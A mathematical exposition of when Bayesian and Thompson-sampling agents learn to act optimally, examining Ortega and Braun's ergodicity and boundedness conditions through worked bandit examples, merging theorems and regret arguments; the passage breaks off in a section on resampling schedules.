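# Ergodicity and stability over time as conditions for learning in Bayesian and Thompson-sampling agents

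## What it means for an agent to learn, and what ergodic and stationary mean

Thompson sampling is a way of acting in an unknown environment. The agent keeps a probability for each candidate description of the environment, picks one at random according to those probabilities, acts as if it were true, and then updates the probabilities based on what happens. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for trials of two drugs. If the evidence so far gives one drug a probability of 0.7 of being better, that drug should go to 70% of the next patients and the other to 30%. A good drug therefore keeps getting patients after an unlucky start, so the trial cannot permanently discard it by accident.

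For a long time, most work on Thompson sampling treated it as a rule of thumb for slot-machine problems. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, extended it to a much wider class of control problems and proved that, under certain conditions, the agent's behaviour converges to what suits the true environment. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) conceded that their condition was too restrictive for most real problems. They still thought it clear that such an agent needs "a form of ergodicity" to learn to act optimally. Their intuition was that an agent can learn only if its environment has "temporally stable statistical properties".

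They gave no proof of this. The 2010 theorem gives sufficient conditions for learning, so it does not imply the 2013 remark, which is about necessary conditions. They also did not specify which form of ergodicity they meant or what counts as learning to act optimally.

### The agent, the environment and two levers

At each time step, the agent chooses an action and the environment responds with an observation, which may include a reward. The history is the record of all actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action given the history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation given the history and the chosen action. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps gives the probability of a whole run.

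An agent that does not know its environment starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each member of a set of possible environments called the environment class. After each observation, the agent multiplies each environment's probability by the probability of the observation in that environment, then rescales the results to sum to 1. These updated probabilities form the posterior.

Suppose an agent faces a machine with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ and otherwise nothing, and the agent knows this. The right lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull in the "good" environment and never in the "bad" one. The agent assigns the good environment a prior probability of ¼. It can learn which environment it is in only by pulling the right lever, and one pull is enough.

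A Thompson-sampling agent draws "good" with probability ¼ and then pulls the right lever, since that is the best policy in the good environment. Otherwise it pulls the left. It repeats this before every pull until it has tried the right lever once, which happens on average after three pulls of the left. The number of pulls that remain makes no difference to its choice. (The agent in this example draws afresh at every step. The rule for how long an agent follows one draw is its resampling schedule, and in longer tasks the schedule matters a good deal.)

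A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected reward averaged over its posterior, including the later reward it can gain from what it learns. With n pulls left, keeping to the left lever earns n/2 on average. Trying the right lever once and then staying with whichever lever is better earns n with probability ¼ and (n − 1)/2 with probability ¾, an average of (5n − 3)/8. This is more than n/2 when n exceeds 3, so the agent pulls left if one or two pulls remain, is indifferent at three, and tries the right lever at once if four or more remain.

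Over a long game, the Bayes-optimal agent loses on average ⅜ of a payoff compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start, because with probability ¾ it wastes one pull and loses half a payoff. The Thompson-sampling agent loses on average ¾ of a payoff, because it wastes the same pull in the bad environment and also loses from its three pulls of delay in the good one. Afterwards both agents play perfectly.

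Suppose the Thompson-sampling agent draws "bad" and pulls left. The optimal policy for the good environment would never have pulled left, so if the agent treated its own pull as evidence, it would become certain that the environment is bad merely because of its own random draw. Ortega and Braun prevent this by treating actions as interventions in the causal sense. The update uses the probabilities of the observations given the actions and leaves out the probabilities of the actions themselves.

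In the example the Bayes-optimal agent does better, but it has to plan for every possible future. With two actions, two observations and twenty steps, there are already more than a trillion possible sequences. Ortega and Braun (2013) give this amount of computation as one reason the approach is often impractical. Their other reason is that the agent must fix its whole plan before it has any evidence that its prior is adequate. An agent that cannot compute the best policy can still hold a probability distribution over which policy is best, which Ortega and Braun call policy uncertainty. Thompson sampling draws a policy from that distribution and acts on it. The Bayes-optimal agent picks the policy that performs best on average across environments, while the Thompson-sampling agent picks the best policy for one randomly drawn environment at a time and averages over environments only through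 repeated draws.

In their 2010 paper, Ortega and Braun simulated machines with ten levers whose payoff probabilities were unknown, over 1,000 runs of 1,000 pulls. For each lever that had paid r times and failed f times, their agent drew a number from a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and f + 1, then pulled the lever with the highest draw. This distribution narrows around the lever's true payoff rate as pulls accumulate. They compared the agent with one using Gittins indices, a method that solves such problems optimally when the prior is known and later rewards count for less. The Gittins agent, whose indices had taken several hours to compute in advance, was well ahead in the early pulls, but by the end the two performed essentially the same.

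### Three coins

"Ergodic" and "stationary" are easy to confuse, and the 2013 remark moves from one to the other within two sentences. A process is stationary if its statistical properties do not change with time, so a given pattern of outcomes has the same probability whether one starts watching at the first toss or the thousandth. It is ergodic if long-run averages along a single run do not depend on the starting point or on early chance events.

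A coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, for ever, has both properties. The share of heads tends to 0.9 on every run.

Now suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one with a 0.9 probability of heads and the other with 0.1. Someone draws a coin unseen and tosses it forever. Before the draw, the probability of heads is 0.5 on every toss, and the probability of two heads in a row is 0.41 anywhere in the run. The process is stationary. It is not ergodic, because the share of heads tends to 0.9 in the half of runs where the first kind of coin is drawn and to 0.1 in the other half, but never to 0.5.

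A third coin wears with use, so its probability of heads falls gradually from 0.9 towards 0.1. The coin is not stationary, but its share of heads tends to 0.1 on every run, whatever happened early on. Textbook definitions of ergodicity usually assume stationarity, so most authors would not call this coin ergodic, but it shows that stability over time and independence from early luck are separate properties.

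When an environment responds to actions, the definition of ergodic has to mention the policy. The standard setting is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and the chosen action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls such a process ergodic if, under every policy, the expected time to get from any state to any other is finite. The process is weakly communicating if, for each pair of states, at least one policy achieves this. An agent in an ergodic process will eventually return to every state whatever policy it follows, but in a process that is only weakly communicating, it may have to find a policy that takes it back.

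Ortega and Braun describe their requirement in two ways. Their phrase about temporal stability concerns change over time, as in the worn coin. Elsewhere in the 2013 paper, they say roughly that the requirement ensures the agent can recover from initial mistakes. This concerns whether early events have permanent effects, as the draw from the bag does. An environment can have either property without the other, so the claim under test is two separate claims.

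Any Bayesian learner is in a similar position to someone trying to find out which coin came out of the bag. A prior over environments treats the true environment as drawn once at random and then fixed. Under that prior, the future is not ergodic even if each environment in the class is, and learning means finding out which environment was drawn.

### Why prediction needs neither property

An observer who only predicts needs neither ergodicity nor stationarity. Blackwell and Dubins proved this in 1962. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2007) describes their theorem as apparently the first general mathematical result on the convergence of predictions by successful forecasters.

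Let P be the true probability distribution over infinite sequences of observations, and Q the observer's. Suppose that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that every event to which Q gives probability zero has probability zero under P as well. Write h for the first t observations. Then, with probability 1 under P,

sup over all events A of |P(A | h) − Q(A | h)| → 0 as t → ∞.

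The events A include statements about the entire infinite future, such as "heads will come up in more than half of all tosses". This kind of convergence is called merging.

A Bayesian observer meets the condition whenever its prior gives the true distribution P some positive weight w. The observer's distribution Q is then a weighted average that includes P, so Q(x) ≥ w·P(x) for every finite sequence x, and any event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q.

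We can see why the theorem holds most easily when the true sequence is fixed in advance, with no randomness. Suppose the observer always predicts the symbol with the highest probability under Q. Each time the prediction is wrong, the symbol that actually came had a probability of at most ½ under Q, so Q's probability for the true sequence so far falls by at least half. But that probability can never drop below w. If w is 1/1,024, it can halve at most ten times, so the observer makes at most ten mistakes, however long the sequence runs.

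When the truth is random, the same limit works through a ratio. Let Y be the probability Q gave to the data so far, divided by the probability P gave to them. Under P, the expected next value of Y equals its current value, so Y is a martingale, and a nonnegative martingale converges. The weight w keeps the limit of Y away from zero. Once Y has nearly stopped changing, Q and P must be giving nearly the same probabilities to whatever comes next, because any lasting disagreement would make Y change again.

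Hutter's results on Bayesian mixtures turn this into a bound on mistakes. As Leike presents them, the mixture is expected to make at most 2K + 2√(2KE) more mistakes than a predictor who knows P, where K is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w and E is the informed predictor's expected number of mistakes. For w = 1/1,024 and E = 10,000, the excess is at most about 760. As E grows, the excess shrinks towards zero as a share of all mistakes.

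The theorem requires a condition on the prior, but its argument does not assume that tosses are independent, that the statistics stay the same, or that the effects of early events fade. For the coin from the bag, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.9 kind by nine, so three more heads than tails take the odds from even to 729 to 1. If the prior gives positive weight to the exact law by which the third coin wears, the observer comes to predict that coin as well as its manufacturer could.

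*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging, as well as sufficient; its appendix derives a contradiction from merging without it. The theorem has no consequences where the condition fails, and *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) adds that, on a Bayesian reading, the result concerns only the beliefs of the person who holds the prior. No single prior can cover every sequence, because for any predictor one can write down a sequence that always continues with the outcome to which the predictor assigns lower probability.

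Leike notes that even for coins with a fixed bias, no single Q merges in the full sense with every coin if the bias can be any number between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule, which predicts from the observed frequency of heads, still gets the probabilities for the next few tosses right in the limit, and that is enough for many purposes.

### What acting adds

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and merging still applies to those results. The value of a policy is the expected future reward from following it, usually with later rewards discounted. Leike shows that for any policy the agent follows, the agent's estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value if the true environment has positive weight in the prior. This result does not extend to policies that the agent does not try.

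The two levers show how badly this can go. If the game lasts forever and each reward counts for γ times as much as a reward one step earlier, trying the right lever now beats never trying it when ¼ + ⅜γ > ½, that is, when γ > ⅔. With γ = 0.6, a Bayes-optimal agent therefore pulls the left lever forever. Its probabilities for that lever are always exactly right, but its posterior probability for the good environment stays at ¼. If the right lever is in fact the good one, the agent earns half of what it could have earned.

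The machine in this example never changes, and nothing that happens early has a lasting effect on it. So ergodicity is not enough for every Bayesian agent to learn to act well. A Thompson-sampling agent with the same prior and the same impatience eventually pulls the right lever with probability 1, because until it does, it draws "good" a quarter of the time. The Bayesian agent's failure is not limited to toy machines. Leike reports Orseau's proof that the Bayes-optimal agent does not learn to act optimally in all computable environments, because it explores too little and keeps the bias of its prior.

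An action can also close off later opportunities. Suppose that in the bad environment, pulling the right lever jams the machine, so that neither lever ever pays again. The pull still reveals which environment the agent is in, but the agent can no longer use that knowledge. This is a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which it earns less than it could have elsewhere. An observer that only makes predictions never falls into a trap, because its predictions do not affect what happens next.

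### Three senses of learning

An agent can therefore predict perfectly and still act badly, so "learning to act optimally" needs its own definition. The literature has at least three substantively different ones.

In Ortega and Braun's 2010 theorem, learning means that, with probability 1, the agent's probability of taking each action approaches the probability that the policy for the true environment gives that action after the same history. Their proof covers finite classes of environments and relies on a boundedness condition that they call a stability requirement akin to ergodicity.

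An agent is asymptotically optimal if the difference between the highest value that any policy could still attain from the agent's current history in the true environment and the value of the agent's own policy goes to zero as the history grows. Leike distinguishes stronger and weaker versions, in which the difference goes to zero with probability 1, in expectation, in probability, or only as an average over time. Every version starts the comparison from the history that the agent actually produced, so the agent is not penalized for opportunities it has already destroyed.

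Regret, which does count them, is the expected total reward up to some step m of the policy that is best for the true environment, followed from the start, minus the agent's expected total reward over the same steps. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than m, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. In the long game above, with no discounting and no jam, the Thompson-sampling agent's expected regret never exceeds ¾, which is a stronger guarantee than sublinearity.

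Asymptotic optimality, sublinear regret and convergence of the action probabilities do not always occur together. An agent that has permanently jammed its machine is asymptotically optimal from then on, since no policy could earn anything, but its regret grows by half a payoff at every step. An agent that keeps returning to a worse lever, but less and less often, has sublinear regret even though its action probabilities never settle.

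## The 2010 convergence proof and its two conditions

In *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (2010), Ortega and Braun proved that a Thompson-sampling agent with finitely many hypotheses comes to act as the best policy for its true environment would, if two conditions hold. Their longer 2010 paper on minimum relative entropy contains the same definitions, theorems and proofs. One of the conditions, boundedness, is the ergodicity condition that they called too restrictive in 2013.

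### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun pair each hypothesis about the environment with the policy that is best for it and call the pair an operation mode. If P(m | h) is the posterior probability of mode m after the history h, the agent takes action a with probability

P(a | h) = Σₘ P(a | m, h) · P(m | h).

Drawing a mode from the posterior and acting on it produces exactly these probabilities, so the rule is Thompson sampling with a fresh draw at every step. Ortega and Braun derive this rule from a coding problem. They look for the single agent that is closest, averaged over the prior, to the agent designed for the true environment. They measure closeness by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code built for another.

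The posterior is the one described earlier, in which the agent's own actions count as interventions and carry no evidence. This treatment matters only for agents that randomise over policies. Ortega and Braun show in the 2013 paper that intervening and ordinary conditioning give the same posterior when all actions come deterministically from one policy. A Bayes-optimal agent that has computed a single deterministic plan in advance can therefore use ordinary conditioning.

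### Evidence as a running total

Let m* be the true mode and m a rival. The proof follows the sum

dₜ = Σ ln [ P(o | m*, past, action) / P(o | m, past, action) ],

taken over the observations o of the first t steps. Ortega and Braun call this the divergence process of m from m*. It goes up when an observation was more probable under the truth and down when it was more probable under the rival. The rival's posterior probability is at most P(m)/P(m*) · e^(−dₜ), so if dₜ grows without limit, the rival's probability goes to zero.

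How dₜ behaves depends on what the agent does. Suppose there are two levers, and the true probabilities that the left and right levers pay are (0.6, 0.5). The rival hypothesis is (0.6, 0.9). Pulling the left lever never changes dₜ, because both hypotheses give the result the same probability. Pulling the right lever adds ln 5, or 1.61, if it does not pay and subtracts 0.59 if it does, a gain of 0.51 on average. So dₜ stays constant if the agent always pulls the left lever and rises on average if it always pulls the right one. A Thompson-sampling agent switches between the two levers at random.

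Ortega and Braun deal with this by sorting the steps according to the mode the agent had drawn. For each mode m′, let T be the set of steps at which the agent followed the policy of m′. They write g(m′; T) for the part of dₜ that comes from those steps, and G(m′; T) for its average over the actions and observations that could have occurred there. The g terms add up to dₜ. Every G is at least zero, because the observations come from the true environment, and a true hypothesis on average gives the data at least as high a log probability as a false one does (Gibbs' inequality).

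### From boundedness to convergence

A divergence process is bounded if, for every δ > 0, there is a constant C such that

|g(m′; T) − G(m′; T)| ≤ C with probability at least 1 − δ,

for every mode m′, every time t and every set T of steps up to t. The evidence collected under each policy has to stay within a band of fixed width around its average. Ortega and Braun introduce the condition because, if the growth of dₜ varied too much from run to run, the posterior could end up in qualitatively different places.

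The paper's first theorem states that if all the divergence processes are bounded, then for every δ there is a λ > 0 such that the posterior probability of the true mode m* is at least λ/M with probability at least 1 − δ, where M is the number of modes. To prove this, note that each g is at least G − C and G is at least zero, so each g is at least −C. There are M of them, so dₜ never falls below −MC. The odds of any other mode against m* can therefore grow by at most a factor of e^(MC). With two equally probable modes and C = 1, for example, the odds against m* never exceed e², or about 7.4 to 1, and its posterior probability stays above 0.11.

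A false hypothesis may survive if it is wrong only about parts of the environment that the agent never visits. Ortega and Braun define the core of the true mode m* as the set of modes that behave like m* under the policy of m*. A mode is outside the core if the expected evidence against it, G(m*; T), grows without limit whenever the agent follows the true policy at each step with at least some fixed probability ξ > 0. The condition applies to every step because the agent may have to follow the true policy for several steps in a row to reach the region where the two hypotheses differ. If it follows that policy with probability at least ξ at every step, it will eventually follow it for any given number of steps in a row.

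Under boundedness, the posterior probability of every mode outside the core goes to zero with probability 1 (the elimination theorem). The floor supplies the ξ, since an agent that always gives the truth some minimum probability always has some minimum chance of drawing it. The evidence collected under the true policy then grows without limit, and evidence from the other policies can reduce the total by at most a constant.

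The modes inside the core may survive, and their policies may differ from the true one. The second condition, consistency, rules out such a difference by requiring that if m is in the core of m*, its policy converges to the policy of m*. Ortega and Braun compare this condition to Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which a choice between two options should not depend on circumstances in which they have the same result. In their example, two hypotheses agree on a region A and disagree on a region B, and both policies stay inside A rather than entering B. B can therefore be left out of the comparison, and since the hypotheses agree on A, they ought to lead to the same policy.

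Convergence now follows by splitting the sum in the control rule into modes outside the core and modes inside it. The contribution of the modes outside the core shrinks to zero because their weights go to zero. The modes inside the core all come to give each action the same probability as the true policy. So P(a | h) approaches P(a | m*, h) with probability 1.

Both papers contain two slips in their definitions, neither of which affects the result. They state that G(m*; T) is always zero, which would leave no mode outside the core, but the proofs use only the fact that G is not negative. Their formula for consistency compares the true policy with itself, but the intended meaning is clear from the text.

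### One lever is enough to break boundedness

Neither 2010 paper checks boundedness on an example, but the simplest noisy case can be worked out by hand. A single lever pays with probability 0.6, and the rival hypothesis is that it pays with probability 0.4. Each payout adds ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 to dₜ, and each failure subtracts the same amount. The average gain per pull is 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081. The variance per pull is 0.405² × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.158, so after n pulls the standard deviation of dₜ is about 0.40√n.

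| Pulls | Average of dₜ | Standard deviation | Chance of being within 10 of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.1 | 4.0 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 811 | 40 | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 81,093 | 397 | 2% |

For any fixed C, however large, the chance that dₜ is within C of its average goes to zero as t grows, so this process is not bounded.

The agent still quickly learns which hypothesis is true. Each payout multiplies the odds in favour of the truth by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After 100 pulls there are on average 20 more payouts than failures, which turns even odds into about 3,300 to 1. The rival is still ahead at that point in only about one run in sixty. The average of dₜ grows in proportion to n and its fluctuations only in proportion to √n, so dₜ goes to infinity with probability 1. Eliminating the rival requires the fluctuations to be small compared with the average, but boundedness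 requires them to stop growing.

With independent, identically distributed observations, boundedness can hold only if every possible outcome shifts the evidence by the same amount. A lever that always pays, tested against the hypothesis that it pays half the time, meets this condition because every pull adds ln 2 to the evidence. If the lever instead pays with probability 0.6, the condition fails because a payout and a miss shift the evidence by different amounts, even though the payouts are stationary and ergodic. Ergodicity in the usual sense therefore does not imply boundedness.

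Boundedness also doesn't guarantee that the agent can recover from any initial mistakes, which is roughly how Ortega and Braun describe it in 2013. Suppose that in the true environment the left lever always pays, while the right lever never pays and jams the machine on the first pull, after which neither lever pays again. Under the rival hypothesis, the left lever pays half the time, the right lever pays nine times in ten, and nothing ever jams. In the true environment, the agent's actions fully determine what it observes. Every left pull adds ln 2 to dₜ, before or after a jam, and every right pull adds ln 10. So g equals G, and boundedness holds with C = 0. Neither mode is in the core of the other, so consistency holds as well.

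The theorem therefore applies, and the agent's probability of pulling left goes to 1. But if the agent starts with even odds, it pulls the right lever on the first step with probability ½, and it eventually jams the machine with probability 0.79. Its income does not recover from this mistake, even though its beliefs do. This is consistent with the theorem, because convergence of the action probabilities only describes how the agent behaves after whatever history it has produced, and boundedness is a condition on evidence, so neither involves reward.

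### A rival that agrees with everything the true policy shows

The two-lever example above violates the consistency condition. In the true environment, (0.6, 0.5), the best policy is to always pull left. Under that policy the rival, (0.6, 0.9), makes the same predictions as the truth, so G(m*; T) is always zero and the rival is in the core. But the best policy for the rival is to always pull right, so the two policies never converge. The mode is therefore inconsistent, and the theorem does not apply.

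Ortega and Braun motivate the condition with a slightly different situation, in which both policies stay inside the region where the hypotheses agree. Here the rival's policy pulls the right lever, on which the hypotheses disagree, and this helps a Thompson-sampling agent. While the rival has posterior probability v, the agent samples it, and so pulls right, with probability v. Pulling left leaves v unchanged, so the agent is certain to pull right again eventually, and it does so infinitely often. Each right pull adds 0.51 to dₜ on average, and v goes to zero.

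The agent tests the right-hand lever less often as it grows more certain that this lever is worse. After n pulls of that lever, the expected wait for the next one is roughly e^(0.51n) steps. By this estimate, the agent pulls it about 27 times in its first million steps, losing 0.1 in reward each time.

Almost any realistic class of bandits (problems of choosing between levers with unknown payoffs) contains such rivals. An agent that does not know how good the untried levers are gives some probability to hypotheses in which one of them is better than the lever it now prefers. These hypotheses usually agree, exactly or very nearly, with the truth about the preferred lever. They are the agent's reason to explore, so a consistency condition that excludes them also excludes the problem that Thompson proposed his method to solve.

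### What the theorem leaves out

Ortega and Braun's theorem therefore does not cover the ten-lever machines they simulated later in the longer paper. The levers were noisy, which breaks boundedness. The agent's hypotheses were all possible combinations of ten payoff probabilities between 0 and 1, so there were infinitely many, including inconsistent rivals of the kind just described. The agent still learned to play well. By contrast, another agent in the same simulation, which usually pulled the lever that had done best so far and otherwise chose at random, ended up pulling the best lever only about 60% of the time.

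The theorem does not cover the same paper's second simulation either. An agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid. Each move goes in the intended direction nine times out of ten and otherwise to a random neighbouring square. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 2.5 and moves the agent to a random square. Crossing certain one-way membranes earns 1. These membranes form cups that the agent can enter from any side but leave only through the bottom, so a poor learner can settle into going round in a small circle and collecting the smaller reward. Over ten runs, the Thompson-sampling agent reached an average reward of 0.358 per step. R-learning, an established algorithm for maximising average reward, reached 0.306 with the best of three exploration settings and 0.205 with the worst. Under two of the settings, R-learning improved faster at first, but the Thompson-sampling agent overtook it after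 about 125,000 steps.

For this second problem, Ortega and Braun assume ergodicity in the standard sense, that under every fixed policy the long-run average reward is the same from every starting square. This assumption does not guarantee boundedness, because the rewards the agent sees are noisy relative to its predictions. The agent also models this noise as normally distributed, which is only approximately true, so the true environment is not strictly among its hypotheses. Both simulations are evidence that Thompson sampling works in stable, noisy environments, but they do not illustrate the theorem.

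Ortega and Braun call their two conditions sufficient in the short paper and at the start of the longer paper's convergence section, but in the longer paper's summary they write that "two necessary conditions are assumed". They may have meant only that the proof needs them. They prove that the conditions are sufficient, and the two examples above show that neither is necessary for a Thompson-sampling agent to find the better lever. In *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe both conditions as "arguably quite strong" and prove a different kind of convergence without them. Ortega and Braun mention one environment that violates boundedness, a task that keeps getting longer, and the agent usually does fail there.

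### The truth keeps its weight under any policy

The theorem about the floor can do without boundedness entirely. Let wₜ be the posterior probability of the true mode after t steps, and w₀ its prior probability. Dividing through in Bayes' rule gives

1/wₜ = 1 + Σ [P(m)/P(m*)] · e^(−dₜ),

where the sum runs over the rivals and each has its own dₜ. The next observation o multiplies each term e^(−dₜ) by P(o | m)/P(o | m*). In the true environment o occurs with probability P(o | m*), so the average of this factor is the sum of P(o | m) over all the observations that can really occur, which is at most 1. For the lever that pays with probability 0.6, the factor is ⅔ after a payout and 3/2 after a failure, and its average is 0.6 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1.

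So the expected next value of 1/wₜ is never higher than its present value, which makes it a non-negative supermartingale. (Apart from the constant factor 1/w₀, it is the ratio Y behind the Blackwell–Dubins theorem on prediction.) Ville's inequality says that such a process has a probability of at most 1/K of ever reaching K times its starting value. Therefore

P(wₜ ever falls to w₀/K or below) ≤ 1/K.

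A true hypothesis that starts with a probability of ½ has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 1/200. For the single lever, the standard gambler's ruin formula gives a chance of exactly (⅔)ᵏ that the rival ever gains a factor of 1.5ᵏ on the truth. This equals the limit Ville's inequality sets for the ratio, so the inequality is tight in this case.

The average of the factor is at most 1 for each action separately, so the argument holds however the agent chooses its actions, as long as it chooses each one before seeing the result. The agent may explore, not explore, or take the actions that are worst for it. The environment may change over time, contain traps or depend on its entire past. The argument requires only that the true environment has positive prior probability, and it also works for infinitely many hypotheses.

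It also gives a stronger result than the original theorem. If M modes start with equal probabilities, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true mode's posterior probability stays above δ/M at all times, so the unspecified λ of the original can be δ. The elimination theorem requires a lower bound that holds throughout a run, because the agent must have a minimum chance of drawing the true mode at every step. A bound that held at each time separately would not quite guarantee this.

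### What it takes to eliminate a rival

The true hypothesis can keep some weight without its rivals losing theirs. The Bayes-optimal agent that never tries the second lever keeps its prior probabilities forever and still satisfies the inequality. To eliminate a rival, the agent must keep making observations to which the rival and the true hypothesis assign different probabilities. Ortega and Braun used boundedness to ensure that the evidence from such observations accumulates, but an argument similar to the one above can replace it here as well.

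For each step, define the overlap of the two predictions as

ρ = Σ √( P(o | m*) · P(o | m) ),

where the sum runs over the possible observations. It is 1 if the two hypotheses predict the same and less than 1 if they do not. For a lever with a payoff probability of 0.6 under one and 0.4 under the other, it is 0.980, and for 0.5 against 0.9 it is 0.894. Under the truth, each observation multiplies e^(−dₜ/2) by ρ on average. So if we divide e^(−dₜ/2) by the product of all the overlaps so far, we again get a non-negative supermartingale, and such a process settles down to a finite limit with probability 1. If the product of the overlaps goes to zero, e^(−dₜ/2) must go to zero as well, and the rival disappears. This happens on every run (apart from a set of probability zero) on which the shortfalls 1 − ρ add up to infinity.

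The agent's actual actions must keep revealing a difference between the hypotheses, and that difference must not fade too fast. No band is needed, and noise does no harm. If a lever's payoff probabilities are fixed, each pull contributes the same shortfall, so infinitely many pulls of a lever on which the hypotheses disagree are always enough. Stability over time helps because it makes the thousandth trial as informative as the first, but the shortfalls also add up to infinity if the difference keeps changing and stays above some positive minimum.

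These two arguments are enough to prove convergence for finitely many bandit hypotheses with fixed payoff probabilities. Each rival's e^(−dₜ) is a non-negative supermartingale, so all the posterior probabilities converge. Suppose that some rival's probability stays positive in the limit. Then the agent draws both the rival and the true hypothesis infinitely often, and pulls the best lever of each infinitely often. The rival's probability can stay positive only if both hypotheses assign the same payoff probabilities to these levers. Under each hypothesis, its own best lever is at least as good as the other's, so the two levers must be equally good. Every hypothesis whose posterior probability stays positive therefore has a best lever that really is one of the best, and the probability that the agent pulls an inferior lever goes to zero. The argument uses neither boundedness nor consistency.

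The consistency condition then reduces to a rule for breaking ties. Suppose there are three levers, and both hypotheses give the left and middle levers a payoff probability of 0.6. They disagree only about the right lever, which pays with probability 0.5 under the true hypothesis and 0.4 under the rival. If the true hypothesis's policy is to pull left and the rival's is to pull the middle lever, the agent never pulls the right one. It therefore never learns which hypothesis is true, and it keeps mixing left and middle in the proportions of its prior. Its action probabilities do not converge to those of the true policy, so it fails to learn in Ortega and Braun's sense, even though it loses no expected reward. If both policies break ties in the same fixed order, the action probabilities also converge.

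The comparison also applies to the regions A and B. If two hypotheses agree about everything that either policy can bring about, each policy earns the same reward under both. Each policy is also the best one under one of the hypotheses, so the two policies earn equal reward. Inconsistency therefore doesn't reduce the agent's reward when both policies stay inside A.

Beyond bandits, it is harder to guarantee that the agent keeps seeing evidence that distinguishes the hypotheses. A bandit agent can test a lever with one pull and can always return to a lever it has neglected. In a longer task, the agent may have to follow one policy for many steps before it observes anything informative, and redrawing a mode at every step can interrupt that policy. The agent may also have lost access to the states where the hypotheses differ. The lower bound on the true mode's probability still holds in such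 environments, but it guarantees only that the agent keeps drawing that mode.

### Convergence from a regret bound

*Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2020) proves the convergence of actions in another way, which also covers infinite classes of bandits. The bandit's unknown parameters are drawn from the agent's prior, and the agent chooses among finitely or countably many actions. At every step, a Thompson-sampling agent's probability of taking an action equals its posterior probability that the action is best. A posterior probability is a martingale, since a Bayesian agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction. So the agent's action probabilities are martingales too, and they converge with probability 1.

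This holds without any assumption about regret. Kalkanlı and Özgür also show that the share of steps on which the agent takes each action converges to the same limit. The limit need not be 0 or 1. If the evidence never shows which action is best, the agent keeps dividing its pulls among several actions forever.

They then assume that the agent's Bayesian regret, which is its expected regret averaged over the prior, is sublinear, meaning that the average regret per step goes to zero. Each time the agent takes an inferior action, it adds a positive amount to the regret. If the probability of taking that action converged to anything above zero, the average regret per step could not go to zero. So the probability of the best action goes to 1. (If several actions are equally good, the tie-breaking rule above counts the first in a fixed order as the best.) Someone who sees only which levers the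 agent pulls, and none of the payouts, can therefore identify the best lever by counting the pulls.

Sublinear regret does not have this consequence for agents in general. Kalkanlı and Özgür take a policy whose regret grows no faster than √T over T steps and modify it to play one fixed action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. This adds 1,000 plays of the fixed action in the first million steps, and the regret still grows no faster than √T. If that action is inferior, the modified agent keeps taking it forever at predictable times, and its action probabilities never converge. A Thompson-sampling agent cannot behave like this, because its action probabilities are martingales and must converge.

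The result applies to the ten-lever simulation of 2010, in which Ortega and Braun drew the payoff probabilities from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior. Kalkanlı and Özgür cite bounds by Russo and Van Roy showing that the Bayesian regret of Thompson sampling grows roughly as √T, up to logarithmic factors, in almost all the standard bandit problems. Kalkanlı and Özgür's own guarantee holds with probability 1 under the prior, so with a continuous prior it could in principle fail for a set of payoff probabilities to which the prior assigns probability zero. The argument about finitely many hypotheses has no such exception, because each hypothesis has positive prior probability.

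The theorem has no ergodicity condition, but its setting has both kinds of stability. Each action's average payoff, given the unknown parameters, is the same at every step, and no action affects what later actions can earn.

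## A task that grows longer, and how often the agent resamples

Just before their remark about ergodicity, Ortega and Braun (2013) describe a task in which resampling at every step keeps interrupting the agent's tests. This example is the closest thing in the paper to an argument for the remark.

### A reward after k identical actions

The agent initially considers two environments equally likely. In environment 1, it has to choose action A k times in a row to get a reward of 1, and any B sends it back to the start. In environment 2, A and B swap roles. The agent must be unable to see its progress toward the reward. Otherwise its first action would reveal which environment it is in, since an A moves it forward in environment 1 but not in environment 2.

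A Bayes-optimal agent picks one letter, say A, and chooses it k times. After those k actions the agent knows which environment it is in, because a reward comes in environment 1 but not in environment 2.

A Thompson-sampling agent that draws at every step is in effect tossing a fair coin. Neither environment gives a reward until the agent has chosen the same letter k times in a row, so until then its posterior stays at ½ and each draw is equally likely to give A or B. Let E(k) be the average number of tosses needed for a run of k heads. After k − 1 heads in a row, the next toss either completes the run or restarts the count, so E(k) = E(k − 1) + 1 + ½E(k). Since E(1) = 2, this gives E(k) = 2^(k+1) − 2, or 2,046 steps for k = 10.

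The agent also learns from a run of B's, because k B's without a reward rule out environment 2. The wait for a run of either letter is half as long on average, 2^k − 1 steps, or 1,023 for k = 10. This agrees with Ortega and Braun's figure of "about 2^k".

This chain does not change over time, and a mistake wastes at most k steps. The chain is weakly communicating but not ergodic in the strict sense, since an agent that always chooses B in environment 1 never leaves the start. The agent eventually learns with probability 1, but for k = 100 it needs about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps on average, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

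### Keeping one draw for longer

Ortega and Braun suggest a simple remedy in which the agent resamples only once every k steps. It then finishes its first test after k actions, as the Bayes-optimal agent does.

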